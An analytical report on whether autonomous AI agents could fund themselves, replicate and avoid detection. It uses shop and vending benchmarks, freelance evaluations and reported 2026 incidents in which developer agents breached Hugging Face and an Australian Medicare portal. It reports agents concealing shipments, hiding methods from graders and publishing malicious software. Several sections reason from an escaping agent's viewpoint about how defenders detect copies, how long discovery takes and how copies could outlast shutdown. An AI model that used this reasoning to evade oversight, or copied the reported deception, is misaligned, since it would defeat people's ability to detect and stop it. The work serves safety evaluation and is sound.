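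Delivery, acceptance, payment and profit are separate success signals. Each arrives later than the last and is closer to the aim of continuing to pay for the copies. The agent can observe the first three directly, but it has to calculate profit from records of costs, sales and refunds, and a missing cost can make a loss look like a profit.

### What one sale reveals

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is at most about ten cents a post, so the agent made a profit only if the average post cost less than that to produce. Even then, one week's income would not show whether readers would keep coming.

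A single sale is weak evidence that a strategy is profitable, even when the agent knows its costs. Suppose each attempt costs $50 and a sale brings in $200, so the agent breaks even if a quarter of its attempts lead to a sale. Half of its possible strategies lead to a sale 35% of the time and earn an average of $20 per attempt. The other half lead to a sale 15% of the time and lose an average of $20. If the first attempt leads to a sale, the chance that the strategy is profitable rises from 50% to 70%. If the first sale comes on the fifth attempt, the chance is 44%, because the four failures outweigh the sale.

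To sort these strategies correctly about 95% of the time, the agent would have to try each one about 50 times and keep those that produced at least 12 sales. This also assumes that demand stays the same during the test and that the agent changes nothing else. If it lowers its prices and starts advertising in the same week, and sales rise, it can't tell which change worked.

### A real shop

Anthropic ran into this problem with a small shop in its San Francisco office, described in its *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business roles, and had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run it. The agent's instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make profits by stocking products from wholesalers, and they said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

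The first phase lasted about a month, and the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling some products, particularly tungsten cubes, far below cost. A sale at a loss still produces a payment, so Claudius could mistake it for a success unless it compared the price with what it had paid. For the second phase, Anthropic changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock.

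Anthropic also switched to newer models, gave the agent better research tools and a system for tracking customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. But Anthropic made many changes at once, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

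One of those changes may have reduced profits. Anthropic put a second agent in charge of Claudius as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But the chief executive also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole revenue from a sale. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the chief executive.

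The manager set a minimum profit margin of 50%. But in one message it congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, calling this 208% of the target, and set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. Revenue is easy to measure, but it rises with every sale, including sales made at a loss or later refunded.

Some mistakes would have taken months to show up in the accounts. An employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for the following January, and both agents were ready to go ahead. They cancelled only after another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. People also approved purchases, delivered goods, stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of disputes with customers, so the project did not test whether an agent could run a business alone.

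### A simulated year

Simulation lets researchers observe a year of business without waiting a year. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week. The agent owes a fee of $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

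Card payments reach the agent's account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent therefore learns about sales often, but its final balance also depends on problems that may appear much later. It can see its balance fall without knowing whether the cause is a bad supplier, the wrong price or a slow season.

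The newest models usually make money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over six runs, including the starting money. On the same measure, GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Grok 4.3, an older model, lost nearly all its starting money and ended with $35.

Even a full year is a noisy measure of a strategy. On the benchmark's leaderboard, which averages five runs per model, Claude Opus 5 has $11,182, plus or minus $2,094. Claude Opus 4.7 has $10,937, so their order could easily reverse in another set of runs. An agent running one real business would have only one year's result to judge by, instead of an average of five.

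The final balance may also include money that a real business would later have to give back. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would conceal duplicate shipments, and refused most refunds. These practices raise the balance at the end of the simulated year, but a real supplier could send a bill later, and real customers could ask their card companies to reverse payments.

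An agent can also misread accurate feedback because it suspects a test. The Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) says that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model knew it was being tested and remembered details from the paper describing the test. When a supplier closed, it suspected a set-up, and it mistook customer complaints for test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low rank may partly reflect its reaction to the simulation, so the rank is weak evidence of how the model would run a real shop.

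### Freelance projects and the client's verdict

Fable 5.2 has done much better on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly through online platforms. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

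An agent receives the client's brief and any files needed for the job, then submits its work. Three people compare the work with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The agent doesn't see the professional's version or the evaluators' verdict before it submits, so it has to judge when the work is good enough.

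In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of submissions and incomplete work in 35.7%, including eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. An agent could have caught many of these faults by opening its own files. Poor quality, which affected 45.6% of submissions, is harder to check because it depends on what a client would accept. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to verify and correct their own work, especially when this required inspecting a building design or playing a game.

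Scores have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026. If its chance of success were the same on every project, Claude Fable 5.2 would have an 80% chance of completing at least one of three projects to a professional standard. But each project would have a different client, and any whose projects failed might refuse to pay.

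Agents can get some feedback before the client responds. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added a second agent to criticise each draft and had the first agent revise it, which improved the results. A critic can catch a missing file or an obvious departure from the brief, but predicting the client's decision is harder.

The center learned this when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the average human verdict on four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.33%. The human evaluators could therefore have accepted at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and at most 44% of the Opus 4.8 projects. In one project, GPT-5.5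 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its crude 3D model. A judge would have had to open the 3D model to discover the mismatch.

The index also leaves out some of the work with the slowest feedback. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with the client or take time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. The index does not test whether an agent can find clients or collect payment, and success on it does not guarantee success in a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

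### When an accepted project still loses money

An agent that spends c on each project and succeeds with probability p spends an average of c/p per accepted project. The Center for AI Safety limited spending to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose computing costs are higher. The table shows the highest possible average cost per accepted project under those limits.

| Model | Projects accepted | Spending limit per project | Maximum cost per accepted project |
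|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |

The average project paid a professional about $633, so Fable 5 could have lost money overall despite having the best acceptance rate. These costs are upper limits, because the center chose budgets that most projects would not use up. With a $150 limit and Fable 5.2's acceptance rate of 41.3%, the maximum cost per accepted project falls to $363, which would leave a profit at the average price but not at the median of $200.

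Agents may also succeed more often on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. An acceptance rate can therefore make an agent's income look larger than it is.

### Waiting two weeks for a result

Suppose clients pay two weeks after delivery, and an agent waits for each payment before it tries again. It can make at most 26 attempts in a year, compared with 525,600 if it could check each result in a minute.

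If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 26 independent attempts give only a 23% chance of at least one success. A 99% chance requires 459 attempts, which would take more than 17 years at two weeks each, but less than eight hours at one minute each.

The agent could instead make all 459 attempts at once and have the results in two weeks. At $50 per attempt, it would need $22,950 in advance. On average, between four and five attempts would succeed, so each success would have to bring in $5,000 to cover the total cost.

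Repeated failure is more serious here than in most other subtasks. An agent that gets a server running after hundreds of failed attempts still has a working server, but an agent trying to make a profit has to subtract the money it spent on every failure. If an attempt costs c and brings in v with probability p, its average profit is pv − c. When that average is negative, each further attempt adds to the expected loss, even as the chance of at least one sale approaches 100%.

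Repetition can still help an agent find a better strategy. In the earlier example, testing a losing strategy 50 times would cost $1,000 on average, and an agent that then found a profitable one could earn this back in another 50 attempts. But with a two-week payment cycle, 50 attempts in a row would take almost two years, and the market might change in that time. Running them all at once would take two weeks, but it would require $2,500 at the start, and the offers might compete for the same customers.

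A cheaper model makes parallel attempts more affordable. Andon Labs reports that a simulated year of Vending-Bench costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so seven runs with Sol cost less than one with Astra. Seven real businesses would also each need their own stock and starting money.

The agent's savings limit how long it can wait for results. If it has $1,000 and spends $100 a week, it will run out of money in ten weeks unless it earns something. If each attempt takes two weeks and the agent makes one at a time, it would see at most five results before then. At the earlier probabilities, five attempts would have an 88% chance of producing at least one sale with the profitable strategy and 56% with the losing one, so a sale in that time would not reliably show whether a strategy is profitable.

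### Fast confirmation on a public ledger

Moving money can be much easier to check than earning it. Cryptocurrency networks record transfers on a public ledger, so an agent can look up a payment it has sent and see whether the network has confirmed it, often within minutes. Whoever holds the cryptographic key controls the funds, so the agent can also avoid the problems of opening a bank account.

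RepliBench included a task in which an agent had to create a Bitcoin wallet and send a transaction, and the AI Security Institute found that models handled cryptocurrency transactions well. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that blockchains, the technology behind Bitcoin, free agents from relying on people to open bank accounts, sign contracts or process payments.

A confirmed transfer is also difficult to reverse, so a customer can't easily take the money back. But if the agent pays the wrong recipient or a dishonest supplier, no bank can return the payment.

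The ledger shows that money has moved, but not whether the agent is making a profit. A payment of $200 looks the same whether the agent spent $50 or $500 to earn it. The payment also doesn't show whether the customer will buy again. An agent could therefore know within minutes that it had been paid, but need months to learn whether its income will last.

### Whether agents can already fund themselves

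Qu and colleagues argue that self-funding agents are a near-term possibility. They describe how an agent could progress from using sponsor-paid tools to covering its own costs, copying itself to new servers and adapting its methods. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, which include models, tools, servers, transaction fees and waste from failures and retries. Because these costs include retries, an agent cannot become self-funding simply by trying more often.

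Their case rests on existing technology. Agents have completed paid freelance projects, cryptographic wallets let software control money without a verified human identity, and some computing providers accept cryptocurrency. ITWeb, a South African technology publication, goes further and argues that a self-funding, replicating agent no longer requires new research, because people can already buy each necessary component.

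The main objection is that researchers have demonstrated the components only separately. The Remote Labor Index gives an agent a client's brief, Vending-Bench simulates the market, and the shop in Project Vend depended on human staff. The AI Security Institute also tested the parts of replication individually. None of these experiments required an agent to find customers, complete the work, collect payment and then use the profit to buy servers for its copies.

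An agent that put the parts together could also fail at any one of them. Retrying could help with the steps that give quick feedback, but a pricing mistake might go unnoticed until the agent could no longer pay for its servers.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They find little evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions, and they note a lack of benchmarks measuring revenue and costs together. But they argue that an agent doesn't need to be good at every kind of work or earn money all the time, since a profit in one narrow field might be enough. This reasonably answers the claim that self-funding is impossible, but it doesn't show that any agent has funded itself.

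One piece of evidence cited for caution, a 2.5% result on the Remote Labor Index, is out of date because the best score has since risen to 41.3%. This makes it more plausible that an agent could earn enough from freelance work, but a test of revenue against costs is still missing and matters as much as before.

ITWeb applies a similar standard to an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's test agents compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITWeb does not consider the agents self-funding, because they earned nothing, held no money and bought no computing power. But they ran code on machines that other people had paid for. An agent that takes over computers this way needs no income, but it can use them only until someone notices and shuts it out.

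## Staying in operation and going unnoticed, where silence proves little

RepliBench treats staying in operation as a single domain, persistence. But an agent would have to determine separately whether a copy is running now, whether it will still be running in a month, and whether anyone has noticed it.

An agent can find out in seconds whether another copy is still running by sending it a request, as it would to check a new server. If no reply comes, the connection may have broken or the copy may have been shut down, but the agent can try again a few minutes later.

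The agent cannot tell today whether the copy will still be running in a month. It can confirm that the copy restarts after a crash and that the server's rent is paid, and both make survival more likely, but someone could still close the account next week. The agent has to wait the month to find out, and by then it needs to know about the following month.

The third question may produce no signal. A copy can answer every request as usual while the hosting company's fraud team reviews its account. A short sandbox test can show whether a copy restarts after an interruption, but it reveals little about the other two questions, because it ends too soon and usually nobody in it is looking for the agent.

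### The value of silence

Let q be the prior chance that someone has detected the agent, and s the chance that a detected agent still sees nothing unusual. Assume for now that an undetected agent never sees anything unusual. If an agent sees nothing unusual, the chance that someone has detected it is qs/(qs + 1 − q).

Suppose 100 agents are in the same position, with q = 0.5 and s = 0.8. Defenders have detected 50 of them, and 40 of those see nothing. The 50 undetected agents see nothing either. So defenders have detected 40 of the 90 agents that see nothing, or 44%. An agent that sees nothing can therefore lower its estimate of the chance that it has been detected only from 50% to 44%.

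For other values of q and s, the table shows the chance that someone has detected an agent that has seen nothing unusual.

| Prior chance of detection (q) | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% | 82% | 88% | 90% |

Silence is strong evidence that the agent has gone unnoticed only if defenders who detect it nearly always react in a way it can see. The agent also has to guess how often they do, because it can't count the times defenders detected it without its knowledge.

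Signs of trouble are ambiguous too, because servers also fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose 20% of detected agents and 10% of undetected ones have an outage. With q = 0.5, an agent that has an outage has a 67% chance of having been detected, and one that doesn't still has a 47% chance. An agent that abandoned its server after every outage would be wrong a third of the time.

Repeating a checkable subtask until it succeeds may make an agent less likely to stay unnoticed. If each attempt to open an account has an independent 2% chance of attracting attention, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of attracting it at least once. With s = 0.8, seeing no sign of attention afterwards lowers that probability only to 58%.

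An agent that gets no signal may also guard against scrutiny that does not exist. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide from OpenAI's grader how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR knows, the grader never checked this.

An agent would need a lot of evidence to test whether a precaution works. If 90% of copies last a month without it and 95% with it, a standard statistical test would need more than 400 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agent would learn almost nothing about whether the precaution helped from a single copy that survives the month.

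### Defenders who watch before they act

A defender who finds one copy may have good reason to leave it running for a while. Shutting it down could alert the agent's other copies, while watching it might reveal the machines they run on and the accounts used to pay for them. The defender could then shut everything down at once. Banks' secret reports of suspicious activity can have a similar effect.

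Suppose two agents each have a 50% chance of having been detected. The first agent's defenders have a 20% chance of acting in each week after they detect an agent, so they wait five weeks on average. The second agent's defenders always watch for exactly five weeks and then shut down everything they have found.

After four weeks with no response, the first agent's chance of having been detected has fallen to 29%, because defenders who knew about it would probably have acted by then. The second agent's chance is still 50%, so its four weeks without a response are no evidence that it went unnoticed, even though both groups of defenders take the same average time to respond.

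Waiting can't make even the first agent certain that it is undetected, because defenders could detect it at any time. Suppose they also have a 5% chance each week of detecting an agent they had missed, and may act on it that same week. Let r be the ratio of detected to undetected agents among those that have seen nothing. A week later, this ratio is 0.8(r + 0.05)/0.95, and over many weeks it settles at about 0.27. The chance that defenders have detected an agent that has seen nothing therefore levels off at about 21%, however long it waits.

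### Discovery and response in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to discover an agent's action and respond to it. The agents were not trying to replicate. All the incidents happened during AI developers' own training and testing, so the developers had detailed records to search afterwards.

Hugging Face detected its intruders within five days of the start of the compromise. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, places the detection earlier that week. By publication, the company had removed the attackers' access and revoked the affected credentials.

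OpenAI took longer to recognise that its own agents were responsible. A monitoring alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and it found the connection with Hugging Face the next day. But its staff had already seen signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated another alert, traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided that the test could continue.

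OpenAI took the affected software offline on 5 July, after an outage, but resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. It responded on a much larger scale on 20 July, and within hours staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

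After the alert on 27 June, eight days passed before staff took the software offline. An agent that read the delay as evidence that nobody had noticed would have been wrong. OpenAI had misjudged the early signs rather than deliberately waiting, but an agent could not have told the difference.

Discovery took much longer after an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament: the agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the unauthorised access happened in June, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that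 a review found the activity in mid-August.

Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, and another four before it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The agency's staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government had not detected the breach itself, and that the prime minister said an investigation would examine why.

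The longest delays were at Anthropic. The earliest of the three incidents in which its models reached real organisations dates from April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that its first search had missed some records, and that in August it found a fourth incident, from January.

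The runs in these four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The January and April runs had ended months before anyone discovered what had happened.

Some defences did respond quickly. In one of the incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. Anthropic learned of the incident only through its July review. One defender's reaction, or lack of one, therefore doesn't show whether others have noticed or whether anyone will notice later.

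The Hugging Face incident also prompted Anthropic's review and the OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare breach. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. OpenAI is reviewing tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An agent could therefore correctly believe that nobody has noticed it, but have already left evidence that will expose it once someone has a reason to look.

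Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that detection had taken at least several days in every case known by early August, and weeks or months in some. These cases don't establish a typical discovery time, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered, and the usual delay may be longer. An agent on a rented server would also leave no record of its reasoning with a developer, although the server provider would still have account and payment records.

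Future delays may be shorter because developers have improved their monitoring since July. OpenAI estimates that its new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An agent that relied on the delays of early 2026 could therefore overestimate how much time it had.

### Long survival as evidence

A copy's survival for a year is good evidence that its arrangement is safe, though a single quiet day may mean little. Suppose that in half of the possible arrangements of provider, account and payment method, a copy has a 1% chance of being lost each week, and in the other half it has a 20% chance. An agent picks one without knowing which kind it is. After ten weeks without a loss, the probability that it picked a safer arrangement has risen from 50% to 89%.

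How strongly an unbroken record suggests a safe arrangement depends on how common safe arrangements are. If 1,000 agents have risky arrangements and ten have safe ones, about 107 of the risky group and nine of the safe group will still be running after ten weeks. All the survivors have the same unbroken record, but 92% of them have risky arrangements. To interpret its own record, an agent would need to know roughly how often others had failed, and copies that have been shut down can't report their failures.

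Survival also shows only that nobody has stopped the copy. A defender may have noticed it and be watching, and until the defender acts, the copy would have the same perfect record as one nobody had found. The calculation assumes a constant weekly risk, but if a defender watches for three months and then acts, the risk is almost zero at first and very high later.

Even if the risk is constant, a short record of survival is weak evidence of future survival. Suppose an agent knows nothing about its daily chance of survival and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After surviving n days, its chance of surviving another m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A copy that has lasted 30 days has about a 51% chance of lasting another 30. To be 95% sure of lasting another 30, it would need to have survived 569 days, or about 19 months. An agent with prior information about its provider might need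 less time, but only if that information was correct.

This evidence comes too late for the decisions that depend on it most. The agent has to choose a provider, an identity and a way to pay before its first copy starts, and each choice may leave a record. In the earlier example, one quiet week raises the chance that the arrangement is safe from 50% to only 55%, and four weeks raise it to 70%. If the agent tested arrangements one at a time for ten weeks each, it could test about five in a year.

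An agent could test several copies at once, as long as the discovery of one did not expose the others. But a copy's survival would still not show which of its choices had kept it running, so the agent might keep a useless precaution and change something that mattered.

Failure may teach the agent even less. An agent with only one copy can't learn from a shutdown, because nothing is left running. If there are other copies, they can find out within minutes that one has stopped responding, but not which action exposed it, and that action may have happened months earlier.

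## What scores from repeated attempts show about risk

The best model in the AI Security Institute's April 2025 tests had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. A reader might conclude that the model could do most of the work of replication as long as it kept trying. That follows only if five things are true:

- The agent would get ten attempts outside the test.
- It could tell which attempt had worked.
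- A failed attempt would leave it free to make another.
- Its attempts would not all fail for the same reason.
- The signal it relied on in the test would also exist in the real world.

If testers measure pass@10 from actual runs, the score already reflects any cause of failure the runs shared, such as a missing skill. But a real bank or cloud provider may remember earlier applications, so failures can be more closely linked in the real world than in the test.

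The table gives the author's judgement of how six subtasks meet these conditions outside a test.

| Subtask | Ten attempts available | Agent recognises success | Agent can continue after a failure | Failures have separate causes | Test signal exists in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a model on a machine the agent controls | Yes, except on very slow hardware | Yes | Usually | Partly: too little memory defeats every attempt | Yes |
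| Breaking into a machine | Yes, with enough targets | Yes | Until the owner reacts | More so across different targets | Yes for access, no for flags |
| Renting a server | Usually | Yes | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Passing an identity check | Only a few | Provisionally | Often not | Rarely: a false document keeps its flaws | Late and reversible |
| Earning a profit | Few in a row | Late | Until the money runs out | Partly | Yes, but slow |
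| Going unnoticed | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

Installing a model comes closest to meeting all five conditions, so a high pass@10 on that subtask is good evidence of a real ability. On a simulated identity check, the same score would mostly show what an agent could do if banks responded immediately, explained their decisions and kept no record of its failed attempts.

### How each score misleads

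If attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a pass@1 of about 7%. An agent that can't recognise success has to choose blindly among its ten results, so its chance of choosing a working one is still about 7%, and pass@10 overstates its usable ability about sevenfold.

Pass@1 understates the risk from an agent that can recognise success. With the same 7% chance per attempt, such an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 97% chance within fifty.

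An average pass@1 also hides how successes are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs on a set of ten tasks. One has a 60% chance on every task, while the other always completes six and never completes the other four. With ten attempts per task, the first agent has a 99.9% chance of completing the whole set, and the second has no chance. The AI Security Institute's later figure of over 60% is an average of this kind, so it can't show on its own how much the models would gain from retrying.

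METR (2024) nevertheless recommends scoring agents by their average success. Its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities uses mostly routine tasks, which an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. METR argues that an agent that succeeds at such tasks only 10% of the time would be extremely unlikely to complete anything that required dozens of them in a row.

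If an agent with a 10% success rate gets one attempt at each of 24 tasks, its chance of completing them all is 0.1^24, which is practically zero. But if it can recognise each success, keep it and make up to 44 independent attempts per task, the chance rises to about 79%, and it would need roughly 240 attempts in all on average. A 10% success rate is therefore reassuring only for tasks with poor feedback or penalties for failure.

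Retries also have a large effect on METR's overall score. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long a person would need to do them, with each level about four times as long as the one below. METR adds up the agent's average success rates across the levels to get a number L, then converts this to a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. One of its illustrative agents scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the last two, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If the same model had ten independent attempts at every task and recognised its successes, and all tasks within a level were equally hard for it, L would rise from 3.34 to about 4.65 and the horizon to 10.5 hours.

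METR makes an exception for tasks where a single success would be enough to cause great harm, such as building a bioweapon. For these tasks, it suggests giving the agent about ten times the usual budget and letting it choose between parallel efforts, retries and one long attempt. This is a better measure than pass@10 because the agent has to recognise success for itself.

METR also objects to any threshold based on whether a model succeeds at least once, because the result depends too much on luck. An agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass a test that requires one success in ten attempts about half the time, so two teams testing the same model would disagree about half the time. A developer could also repeat the test until it got the result it wanted. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty slowly. With seven successes in 100 runs, the estimated pass@10 is 52%, but the 95% confidence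 interval still runs from about 29% to 77%.

### Arguments from inability

In an inability-based safety case, it is safer to overestimate the model's abilities than to underestimate them. Suppose an agent almost never passes a simulated identity check even once in ten attempts. If the simulation is no harder than a real check, the agent should do even worse with a real bank, which would allow fewer attempts and give less feedback.

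A low pass@10 is much weaker evidence of low risk when the agent can retry freely. An agent with a pass@10 of 5% would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. For a subtask where the agent can check whether it succeeded, the developer has to choose the k in pass@k by estimating how many attempts an agent could make.

One way to set that number is by cost. METR recommends giving each task a computing budget of at least twice what a person's labour would cost. If one attempt costs a tenth as much as the person, the budget covers at least 20 attempts. METR concedes that success at 20 times the human cost could still be concerning, though it found in 2024 that agents generally made poor use of much larger budgets.

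The developer also has to show that a low score isn't due to chance. Under METR's protocol, if the case depends on 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, the whole confidence interval has to lie below it. If it doesn't, testers should either rerun all the tasks, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

A model can look less able than it is if testers do too little elicitation, which means using training, instructions and tools to bring out its full ability. In separate guidelines, METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which testers can easily fix, from real limits. Spurious failures include submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left and refusing on ethical grounds. METR advises testers to repair such a failure and continue, rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Poor judgement of probabilities is a real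 limit, which testers should try to improve on practice tasks but leave uncorrected in the final test. METR describes these categories as reasoned guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

An argument that an agent is unable to replicate is stronger when the agent fails to recognise success because it lacks information than when it fails because it checks carelessly. When Sethi and colleagues told a model to state whether its tool had returned usable data, nearly all its dishonest answers disappeared. A safety case should not depend on an oversight that one sentence can fix. But if a bank keeps its suspicions secret, no instruction to the agent will reveal them.

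METR also warns about lucky successes. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on repeated runs of one task, the variation might come from a lucky guess, a software fault or ambiguous instructions. These scores give a high pass@k but a modest average, so a large gap between the two is a reason to read the run records before drawing conclusions from either.

Developers have not always allowed for repeated attempts. Anthropic (2026) records that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (generating several answers and selecting the best). It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began tracking such gaps. By February 2026 it had a different difficulty in showing that a model lacked a capability. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling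 this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. It also says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Both practices suit checkable subtasks, where real users or agents could make far more attempts than the testers did.

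### Routes around an uncheckable subtask

An inability argument might rest on one subtask that the agent can't do reliably and can't practise, such as the identity check. The argument works only if every route to replication includes that subtask. RepliBench places the identity check among the ways of obtaining resources, but an agent that takes over someone else's machine needs no bank account, income or approval from a provider.

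*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* showed that this route works against weak targets, where Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of runs. Some agents in that study downloaded the model's files from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. An agent that meets an obstacle may therefore find a way around it that the testers had not considered.

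The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems followed only part of this route. The essay *On the Loose* points out that they neither copied their weights nor tried to obtain replacement computing power. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, where staff could have switched the agents off.

Taking over a machine also makes another uncheckable subtask harder. The agent avoids the identity check but has a greater need to stay unnoticed.

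Palisade argues that copying could outpace detection. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes in its tests, while organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report. In ten days, one copy could make 240 hour-long attempts. At 6%, the lowest success rate in the three rounds of copying, those attempts would produce about 14 new copies on average.

The calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets with suitable processors, which Palisade considers hard to find. Attempts would also fail for shared reasons, since one software update can fix the same weakness on thousands of machines. The ten-day median covers intrusions of all kinds, and a copy that occupies an expensive processor may attract attention sooner. But Palisade notes that companies running AI models routinely move very large files, so the copying might not stand out.

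Breaking into a machine instead of renting one saves fairly little money. Palisade puts the rent for a machine that can run its smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. The larger model needs hardware that costs $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 for 30 days. An agent that could earn this much and rent openly would have little reason to risk a break-in, so breaking in matters most for an agent that can't pass an identity check or can't earn money.

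A human accomplice could also get an agent past the identity check. *On the Loose* reports that its author has met people, some of them well resourced, who intend to release self-sustaining agents.

The objection therefore defeats a safety case that relies on the identity check alone. It is a weaker objection to one that relies on the difficulty of staying unnoticed, because an agent has to stay unnoticed on nearly every route that people would want to block. The exception is an agent that is allowed to operate openly. *On the Loose* proposes letting lawful self-sustaining agents do business under permanent identifiers, so that service providers could exclude those that commit crimes. Such an agent would not have to hide, at least until it broke the rules.

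### Survival among many copies

Even if there is no way around a subtask whose success can't be checked, many copies could attempt it at once. Those with poor precautions get shut down, so after a while most of the remaining copies have good ones, without any copy having to check whether its own precautions work.

In the earlier example of 1,000 copies with risky arrangements and ten with safe ones, most survivors after ten weeks still have risky arrangements. After 30 weeks, about 86% of survivors have safe arrangements, with about seven safe copies and one risky copy remaining. Survivors that copy themselves and keep the same provider and payment method can pass on a good arrangement even if they can't identify what makes it good.

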